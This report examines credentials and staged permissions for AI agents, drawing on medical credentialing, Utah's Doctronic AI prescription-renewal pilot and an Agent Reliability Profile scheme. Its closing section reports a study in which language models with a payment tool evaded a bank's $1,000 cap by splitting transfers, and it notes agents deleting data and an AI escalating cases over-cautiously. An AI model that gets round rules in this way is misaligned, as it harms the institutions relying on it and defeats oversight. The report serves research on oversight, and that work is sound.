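# Credentials for AI agents: evidence of reliability, wider permissions and monitoring

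## What would a credential for an AI agent be?

A credential for an AI agent is a statement by an issuer, backed by evidence, that a particular AI system may do a stated kind of work, under stated conditions, for a stated time. The idea comes from how professions admit people to risky work. A trainee starts with a narrow job under supervision and is allowed to do more as their record of good work grows. An agent at a bank might likewise begin by drafting payment corrections for a clerk to approve and later make some of them alone. The credential would show why this was considered safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at least in finance, no published standard specifies how to state what an agent may do in a form that others can test.

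### Agents, deployments and permission to act

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through tools. A tool is an outside function the model can call, such as an email account, a payment system or a code repository. The model writes a structured request, the software around it (the "harness") carries out the request, and the model uses the result to decide its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created for one common protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world as well as read from it.

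A person usually reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether to rely on it before it has any effect. When an agent sends an email or releases a payment itself, a person may review the action only afterwards or not at all, and some actions can't be undone. It is also harder to tell whose permission the action rests on because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the access keys and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

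Asking a person to approve each step has limited value. *Back to the Future*, a post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" by reflex. It also describes how an agent with broad access may try unexpected routes to its goal and delete a whole dataset in the process.

Permission has to be granted to something specific, and a model's name is not specific enough. Hsu and colleagues propose granting it to a deployment, which is one configured agent in use at a given time, identified by its model version, harness, tools, access rights, operating environment and accountable owner. An agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live access to a bank's systems are different deployments with different risks.

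### How a doctor comes to be trusted

American medicine divides the decision to trust a doctor among several bodies, each of which looks at different evidence.

Doctors take examinations early in their path to practice. OpenAnesthesia's *Licensing of Physicians* (2020) lists a medical degree, an accredited residency and all three steps of the national licensing examination among the basic requirements. Examinations test knowledge with comparable questions, so candidates' results can be compared, but no patient is at stake and a pass shows little about conduct on a ward. Residency, the supervised hospital work that follows medical school, provides some of that missing evidence. Supervised training can last as long as seven years, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Is Your Doctor Board Certified?*, and senior doctors watch the trainee handle real cases. This evidence is much richer, but it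 comes from work in which someone else was ready to step in.

A state medical board then grants the licence. Applicants document their education, training and work history, and disclose health problems, malpractice settlements and criminal convictions, as *About Physician Licensure* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) explains. Doctors usually renew every one or two years. The licence is evidence of general fitness to practise and of an acceptable record. It is also very broad. FSMB calls state licences "undifferentiated", meaning that boards do not tie them to a specialty, so a psychiatrist and a heart surgeon hold the same kind.

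A specialty certificate is evidence of a doctor's knowledge and judgment within one field. Certification is voluntary, but about 90 percent of the country's 1.1 million physicians are certified, according to Consumers' Checkbook. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella body for 24 certifying boards, describes in its *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021) a process that starts after residency and continues through repeated assessment. ABMS also says that certified doctors tend to provide safer care and have better clinical outcomes. However, it has an interest in that conclusion, and a correlation cannot show whether certification improves doctors or better doctors keep up their certificates.

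A doctor still needs clinical privileges, which hospitals grant for specific treatments, to perform a given operation in a given hospital. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, makes this a requirement for hospitals that take part. NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020) summarises the rule that practitioners must work within the scope of their privileges, under criteria that the hospital's governing body sets. A privilege is evidence that a particular hospital has reviewed a doctor's record for a particular kind of work and accepted it.

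Even then, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a period of focused review for every new privilege. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation." The review begins on the day the hospital grants the privilege, so the doctor is already doing the work while colleagues examine charts, observe procedures and follow outcomes. The hospital must decide beforehand on the criteria and on a method for setting the length of the review. The data must include work done at that hospital, though a doctor with few cases there may supplement them with records from elsewhere. A celebrated surgeon who moves to a hospital across town goes through the review again, because the new hospital lacks evidence of how the surgeon performs the procedure there.

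Review continues for as long as the privilege lasts. Under Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, the medical staff must look at performance data at least every 12 months and use it to continue, limit or revoke each privilege. Repeated reviews can show trends, which a single test cannot. Discipline deals with bad trends and single bad events. Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) sets out duties to investigate concerns about a doctor's practice and to offer a fair hearing and an appeal over decisions to reduce, suspend or revoke privileges. A disciplinary record shows only the failures that somebody noticed and pursued, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

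Hospitals often fall short of this. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports medical-staff faults in 973 of the 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025. Some hospitals judged every specialty on the same generic figures, such as completed records and length of stay, which reveal little about an anaesthetist or a psychiatrist. Some practitioners' files contained no focused review, and surveyors found practitioners performing procedures they had no privileges for. Anyone who copies the system for software should expect the same failures, because they come from busy institutions rather than from anything peculiar to doctors.

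### Licence, certificate, privilege, credential

A *licence* is legal permission from a public authority to do a broad class of work that is unlawful without it. A *certificate* is a body's statement that a person, product or organisation met a standard. It may impress an employer, but it does not by itself permit anything. A *privilege* is permission from a particular institution to do particular things there. Aviation makes a similar distinction between broad and narrow permission, with a pilot's certificate separate from a type rating, which covers a particular type of aircraft (Lovén, 2026, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*).

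*Credential* has the loosest meaning of the four terms. Hospital staff use it for any document that supports an application, and they call the work of checking those documents "credentialing". Computer security specialists use it for a password, key or token that opens a system. In this report it means the statement defined at the outset, about what a deployment may do and on what evidence. It is closest to a hospital privilege with the supporting file attached. Whether an agent is enough like a practitioner for this comparison to guide policy is a separate dispute.

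### The layers of agent assurance

Several other documents could be mistaken for such a credential. Hsu and colleagues sort them into five layers and illustrate the layers with an imagined bank agent that handles payment exceptions, which are payments that need repair because they have failed or do not match their records.

| Layer | Question | What it examines | The bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
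| Model and product evaluation | Does it do well on defined tasks? | A model or product | The vendor's tests show reliable work on multi-step reconciliation |
| Institutional governance | Does the company manage AI risk soundly? | The whole company | The bank forbids autonomous movement of funds and requires human approval of messages to customers |
| Deployment assurance | What may this deployment do, and how good is the evidence? | One configured agent | The bank's own tests support a claim limited to reading, analysing, drafting and internal notes |
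| Identity and authority | Which agent is this, and for whom does it act? | The running agent and its access keys | The payments platform confirms which deployment is calling and what it may do |
| Runtime control | Should this action go ahead now? | A single action | Software blocks an attempted transfer and logs it |

A benchmark score belongs in the top row. It records how a model or product performed on tasks chosen by a developer or testing body, much as an exam does for a medical student. A good score can reduce what the bank still has to prove, but it cannot show how the agent will behave with the bank's data, tools and access rights, because the benchmark did not include them.

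ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, belongs to the second row. Hsu and colleagues call it the existing regime closest to certifiability. Accredited outside auditors use it to certify a company's management system, which includes its policies, roles and procedures, but they don't certify the behaviour of any particular agent. Similarly, a hospital's accreditation doesn't prove that a particular surgeon can replace a hip.

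Identity credentials are the easiest to confuse with credentials of competence, because both are called credentials and they often use the same technology. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, maintains a format called verifiable credentials. An issuer signs a set of claims cryptographically, a holder keeps them, and a verifier checks that they are genuine and current. The format can carry a driver's licence, a diploma or a professional certificate, as CADE's *W3C publishes draft update to verifiable credentials standard* explains, so it could also carry a claim about an agent's reliability. The signature would prove who made the claim and that nobody had altered it, but not that the claim was correct. W3C warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth" of what a credential contains, and leaves verifiers to apply their own rules before they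 rely on it.

The main American government work on agents' identity is a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked how companies should identify agents, prove that identity, limit and delegate access, and tie each logged action to a responsible person. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). These questions matter in practice because people commonly give agents their own passwords, after which nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. But none of the questions concerns how often an agent does its job correctly, and an agent with a proven identity and valid access rights can still repair payments badly.

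Hsu and colleagues see the gap in the middle row. They would fill it with an Agent Reliability Profile, a signed record of what one deployment may do, in what setting, with how much independence and under what controls, together with the supporting evidence. In the bank example, the other layers depend on this Profile. The agent's identity credential points to it, so the payments platform can look up what the agent may do. The runtime software enforces the Profile's limits. When the vendor ships a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee learns of the suspension the same day.

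The example is tidy because it is invented. The paper it comes from is a working draft, and several of its authors work for MLCommons, the non-profit that would sponsor the scheme. The paper describes compiling Profiles for real deployments as a future step. The Profile in the example also relies on the bank's tests of its own agent. A Profile provides evidence, but the bank still decides how much risk to accept through its governance process. A credential in the full sense would combine the evidence with that decision, as a hospital does when it reviews a surgeon's file and then grants the privilege.

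### What any credential must settle

A credential's designer has to decide what it covers, what evidence supports it, how long it lasts, how the agent is monitored, and who makes the decisions. Medicine defines scope broadly through licences and narrowly through privileges. A narrow scope for an agent has to specify its tasks, setting, actions and degree of independence, since a change in any of these can change the risk. The evidence could come from a vendor's tests, supervised work where the agent will be used, or an outside assessor. Focused review in medicine is a precedent for requiring supervised work in the place of use even when the other evidence is strong.

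Agents differ most from doctors in how long a credential can last. A surgeon's licence can reasonably run for a year or two because a surgeon's skills rarely change overnight, but an agent's behaviour can change on the day its vendor replaces the model. In two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, Hsu and colleagues let the Profile run for one month, or until any material change to the model or the controls if that comes sooner. Monitoring has to cover the time in between, with measures that fit the permission. A count of completed tasks would be a poor measure of an agent's attempts at forbidden payments, just as length of stay is a poor measure of an anaesthetist's performance.

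State boards, specialty boards and hospitals share authority over a doctor's credentials, and a doctor who loses privileges can appeal. Hsu and colleagues would let the institution that runs an AI agent vouch for it, test it, or have an independent assessor test it. They do not specify who would qualify as an assessor or what rules would govern conflicts of interest.

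## What happened when Utah let AI renew prescriptions in stages?

Utah has run the main live trial of staged permission for an AI agent. An AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for patients in the state. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the plan is for them to check fewer as the system's record grows. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. State and federal laws don't otherwise allow software to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to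 refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the state granted

The permission came from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The legislature created the Office in 2024 to run a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state sets aside particular rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement. The Division of Professional Licensing therefore signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* along with the Office and the company. Although titled a draft, the agreement carries all three signatures, the last dated 24 October 2025.

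The agreement runs for 12 months from that date and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Doctronic did not start renewing prescriptions until December, a state spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

During the trial the Division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. The doctor named on the prescription gets similar protection, as long as they have no other role in the renewal and no direct contact with the patient. Other laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. Each month the company must tell the Office how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

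The parties also agreed that the document "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state, and Doctronic may not advertise its participation without written consent. This makes the agreement weaker than a credential, because Utah lifted a rule to collect the evidence it would need before issuing one.

Doctronic had little relevant evidence beforehand. Its proposal, attached to the agreement as Schedule B, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing medicine is still right, and Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors.

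### From pill bottle to pharmacy

To renew a prescription, a patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Next, the AI asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

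If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, the AI approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Cases outside the guidelines go to a doctor automatically, and patients can ask for one at any point. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only the 192 medicines on an attached list, which runs from vitamins to blood thinners. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May says the list also excludes injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Both need blood tests to be used safely,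 as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out.

The agreement defines the medicines more tightly than it defines the agent. It covers the company's "artificial intelligence technology" without naming a model version, and it doesn't require the system to return to the first phase after an update. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the system regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. Under the definition that Hsu and colleagues use, a substantially updated system would be a new deployment. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Mello is also on the state's list of advisers on healthcare AI.

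### Three phases and the missing pass marks

Doctronic's proposal sets out three phases of review. Utah later signed a similar agreement with a second company, Legion, for psychiatric medicines. In that agreement, the state specified numbers for the first two phases.

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's review | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | None | Above 98% agreement |
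| Two | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | None | Above 99% agreement |
| Three | All later cases | A monthly sample (5–10% for Doctronic) | None | None given |

Schedule B lists "benchmarks" for Doctronic, but the proposal gives no value that any of them must reach, so no particular result would oblige the state to hold the system back or entitle the company to move to the next phase. The Phase One benchmarks are the share of requests that the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and Phase Three adds speed and a customer-satisfaction score.

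It is also unclear whether the 250 refers to patients or to decisions in each drug class. Under the signed text, doctors review the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also says 250 patients. But Medical Economics reported 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The attached list sorts the medicines into nine groups, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If those are the classes, Phase One would cover 2,250 decisions and Phase Two another 9,000.

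Counting renewals separately for each drug class would be safer, because 250 blood-pressure renewals are little evidence of how the system handles antidepressants. The Office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the parties may have adopted that rule after signing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also differs from the signed text on Phase Two, describing a review of 10 percent of cases instead of a full review.

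Legion's terms are narrower and easier to enforce. Its AI may renew only non-controlled maintenance medicines for mental health, such as common antidepressants, and may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. To pass, it can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000, so an outsider with the monthly figures could tell whether Legion had passed.

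But high agreement is reassuring only if the doctors examine each case properly, and reviewers can start approving by habit. The pass marks also don't distinguish a disagreement over paperwork from one over a dangerous drug interaction. How much 250 or 1,000 cases can show about rare harms is a separate statistical question.

### The results

The state first reported on Doctronic about three months after launch. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot, the Office said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust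 evidence of benefits, because most measurements of them were planned for later phases.

In May the state published figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who judged the escalation appropriate in 69 percent of them and overly cautious in 31 percent. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report these percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

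Together, the percentages mean that the first doctor agreed with the AI's handling of about 85 of every 100 cases. Most of the other 15 or so were needless escalations, which take up time but are unlikely to hurt anyone. In about six, the AI recommended a renewal that the doctor was not ready to approve, and these cases matter more for safety.

The May data also included a higher figure: at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended one. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first did not approve the renewal, so this procedure can only raise the score. Second doctors might have objected to some of the approved renewals if they had reviewed those too. A fairer test would have two doctors judge the same random sample, so that the AI's disagreements with doctors could be compared with doctors' disagreements with each other. The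 state reported in its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, but it gave no figures for either rate.

Both percentages are also limited because the doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could make the same mistake.

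The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, covering January to September, that Doctronic had reported to the state. The public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic, citing these figures, reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in those cases both doctors disagreed with the AI. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

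Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is less than 26 percent, far below the 72 percent of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal by May. At that earlier rate, 2,317 requests would have led to about 1,670 recommendations for renewal. Many requests may never have become cases, because patients gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. The AI may also have become more cautious after May. The published account does not define "completed", a puzzling term given that a doctor had to approve every renewal for at least much of that period. Without a count of requests at each step, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

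The company's 97 percent matches the May figure for approval by either of two doctors. If it is the same measure, "agreement with human doctors" is a generous description of it. The figure could also come from the 13 flagged renewals, which would be 3 percent of about 430 reviewed renewals. That total is plausible if the AI completed fewer than 600, but the match may be a coincidence. At either 91 or 97 percent, Doctronic would have missed the 98 percent that Utah requires of Legion in its first phase.

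### Who checked the work

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic employed the doctors behind the May figures. They are clinically trained to judge renewals, but their employer gains if the system advances. The company also supplied the risk ratings for disputed cases. The state set no minimum score and relied on the company for the scores it received.

By the time of Fierce Healthcare's article, about seven months after launch, the Office had started an independent review. The state's slides for the medical board also list third-party validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot. In November Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was "only now reviewing" the company's figures, through ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. Volunteers from outside the company are a better check than its own staff, but they could still miss important errors if they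 see only the records that the AI collected. The agreement also sets no pass mark for them to apply.

Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Office now also expects companies in its sandbox to publish a quarterly report that gives the pilot's current phase, the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it. The report should also compare how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers against a measured rate of disagreement between humans. The published Doctronic figures don't include that human baseline.

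### The medical board's objection

Doctronic promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. But in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It called for the programme's immediate suspension pending further discussion. The board argued that each renewal is a new medical decision that requires someone to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It warned that a patient who keeps refilling without that check may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

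The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal before it went out. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the data with them.

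The officials' main argument holds only for Phase One. The board's worry is stronger for Phase Two, when a doctor reviews each prescription only after it has gone out, and for Phase Three, when a doctor may not review it at all. The officials wrote that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before it advanced and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't set a numerical threshold for either.

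The Office addressed the critics' concern about missing medical records two weeks later, in its memorandum of 6 May. The Surescripts check shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record could also show falling kidney function, a recent hospital stay or a new pregnancy. The Office conceded that this information matters most in the care of chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers.

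The Office nevertheless decided against making access to records compulsory. It argued that many patients would lose access to the service, since by one estimate 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Other routes to a refill also work with limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office acknowledged that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history.

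As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and record the reasons of those who declined both. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August argued against relying on the AI to catch problems in such patients: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctors asked for more information in 9 percent of recommended renewals, which suggests that missing information is a problem in practice.

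The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, from the list. It recommended asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each refill and referring the case to a doctor if they answered yes to any question. The Office wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. In its slides for the board, the state listed the removal of one drug, better requirements on records and clearer terms on liability among the pilot's enhancements.

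Criticism continued after these changes. On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board's chair with concerns about the pilot and urged the board to press for strong safeguards to protect patients and preserve physicians' oversight. By then or soon after, the Office and the board had set up a joint working group. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, described the group to Fierce Healthcare as a way to do "more and better work".

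### More companies, and a first prescription

Utah allowed other trials before the Doctronic trial had finished. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state launched pilots in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, this time with outside evaluators. The companies now include Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic and Legion. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals, which the state asked the medical board to help evaluate.

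The acne pilot lets an AI system issue a patient's initial prescription, which the Doctronic and Legion agreements both ruled out. This means no doctor has already decided that the medicine is suitable. Doctors must still review every case, as KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports, so the acne system has no more independence than Doctronic's had in Phase One.

Doctronic was still in Phase One when Fierce Healthcare reported on it about seven months after launch, and no later account records a move to Phase Two. The original 12 months ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in November, which implies an extension. The Office has published the pass marks for Legion, but not its current phase or results. Utah has given AI systems new kinds of work through new agreements, but there is no public evidence yet that its first system earned less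 supervision.

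## How can the scope of a credential be stated precisely?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic specified the medicines more precisely than the agent. A credential has to specify both the work and the agent precisely. "This agent is reliable" specifies neither precisely, and no test could prove it wrong. If the agent deletes the wrong file, its vendor can reply that this was the wrong job for it or that somebody should have been watching.

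Good results in one job don't guarantee good results in another. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from a Princeton University project that tests AI agents, reports that an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa, so a score from a single benchmark can mislead. An earlier scheme from MLCommons rates agents on one task at a time, such as airline booking. The rating covers both whether the agent can do the task and whether it stays within the tasks it supports.

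### A claim that a test could refute

Hsu and colleagues build their Agent Reliability Profile around what they call a bounded claim: the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action, under stated controls. They write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does without a person's approval. O is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the agent is meant to work. A⁺ is the set of actions the agent may take, and A⁻ is the set it may not take. C is the control envelope, the limits and checks around the agent.

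Each entry gives testers a way to refute the claim. The claim about T fails if the logs show people approving the agent's proposals by reflex. The claim about O fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain. The claim about actions fails if the agent's access rights allow a kind of action outside A⁺, and the claim about C fails if a control appears in the bank's documents but not in the running system.

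The issued Profile adds four elements to this scope, S(D), giving P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. E is the evidence, F the floors, V the rules for how long the claim holds, and I the identity of the issuer and the deployment. The Profile is still a working draft, and no field results have appeared.

### Autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues adapted their tiers from automated driving. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

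| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | Nobody, because a person does the work | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one client email for a manager to edit and send |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action | The person | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each write to a system |
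| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates unknown patterns |
| T4 | Works without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

An agent whose limits nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The institution must then specify them, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

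The tier depends on what happens in practice, not on the agent's settings. If a bank configures an agent for T2 but its staff approve everything without looking, Hsu and colleagues classify the deployment as T3. They also argue that a higher tier is not always more dangerous, since a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that hands over to someone who has stopped paying attention.

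### The operational design domain

Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function, such as the weather, the area, the time of day and the type of road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so testers have to focus on the essential ones. The domain therefore includes many situations that nobody has tested individually.

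For a financial agent, the domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the severity of a failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to insurance claims, and expect the list to grow. They think a standard can specify only the form of the description, and that each institution will have to write the description itself. Two banks might then describe the same job differently. Their plan's first test of success is whether two institutions can describe the same deployment in the same words.

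### Permitted and prohibited actions

The action classes run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Class | Action | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse | Reconcile figures in memory | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Write code or an email | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
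| A5 | Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly reversible |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
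| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 | Delegate | Create sub-agents | Multiplies what the agent can do |

The order reflects consequences as well as reversibility, so blocking a card comes after notifying a customer, even though a block is easier to reverse. On this scale, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But the scale leaves out data theft, and an agent that reads customer files could do serious harm without changing any records. Hsu and colleagues partly compensate by recording the sensitivity of the data alongside the autonomy tier, as well as five other risk factors, such as the range of people the agent affects.

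The list of prohibited actions, A⁻, is mainly useful for testing, since anything outside A⁺ is already off limits. With the list, testers know which actions to try to provoke, and they can count an agent's attempt at any of them as a failure even when software blocks it.

### The control envelope

The same agent may be acceptable with one set of controls and unacceptable with another. Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 controls in six layers. Four of these layers apply to any agent. Controls on the model might require the agent to write out its plan before it acts. Controls on its tools include narrow access rights and caps on transactions. The harness can hold an action until a person approves it, and can log every tool call. The environment can keep the agent away from live systems or let staff roll back a change. The other two layers apply to teams of agents and to platforms.

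The Profile describes whatever controls an institution has chosen and whether they work. It doesn't set a minimum, so an accurate Profile could describe a weak envelope.

### A coding agent, line by line

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that works on a financial institution's internal software. The agent plans changes, writes the code and opens pull requests, which let others review the proposed code before it is added.

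The credential's tier is T2. A person approves every deployment and every merge of new code into a protected branch. The credential's domain is a defined group of internal services and their code repositories, build system, issue tracker and tests.

A⁺ contains A1, A2, A3 and part of A5, so the agent may read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on a pull request. A⁻ covers merging, deploying, changing access controls or branch protection, changing the build system's configuration, and reading secrets such as passwords. Opening a pull request falls under A5, and merging it falls under A6. A colleague can close a bad pull request, but merged code may already have affected other work by the time anyone notices a fault.

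C contains three controls: human approval for merges, an access token with only the rights the job needs, and full logging. These may not be enough, because tests are programs, and an agent that writes and runs its own tests can do whatever the test machine allows. The catalogue of controls includes a sandbox (an isolated machine), but the example doesn't list one.

The agent must also meet three minimum requirements. It must not attempt a catastrophic action during testing, must recognise the edge of its domain often enough to pass a threshold, and must not leave its tools in an unrecoverable state. The example does not give a number for the threshold or define "catastrophic". An institution would have to supply both before anyone could test the claim.

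The claim does not cover customer-facing systems, or changes that affect access control or live deployment. Any use under looser controls needs a separate assessment. The claim is valid for at most one month.

### What one new tool changes

If the institution gives this agent a tool for merging its own pull requests, A6 joins A⁺, merging leaves A⁻, and human approval for merges disappears from C. The tier also rises to T3 or T4, because nobody approves the agent's most consequential step. Only O stays the same, even though the model and the code it works on have not changed. The earlier tests may still be good evidence about the code the agent drafts, but they cannot show which drafts it would merge without a reviewer.

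Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured how access to a tool affects whether models follow rules. They gave two models the rules of a simulated bank, which capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. The models received the same requests with and without a payment tool. In one example, a model refused to move $2,000 because of the cap when it had no tool, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had one.

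Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only write. With the payment tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63 percent of plain requests and in 85 percent of requests that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke no rules on plain requests but broke them on 76 percent of the ambiguous ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model without a payment tool can only recommend a forbidden payment. Both models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. Still, a written test of either model's knowledge of the rules would have missed most of these violations.

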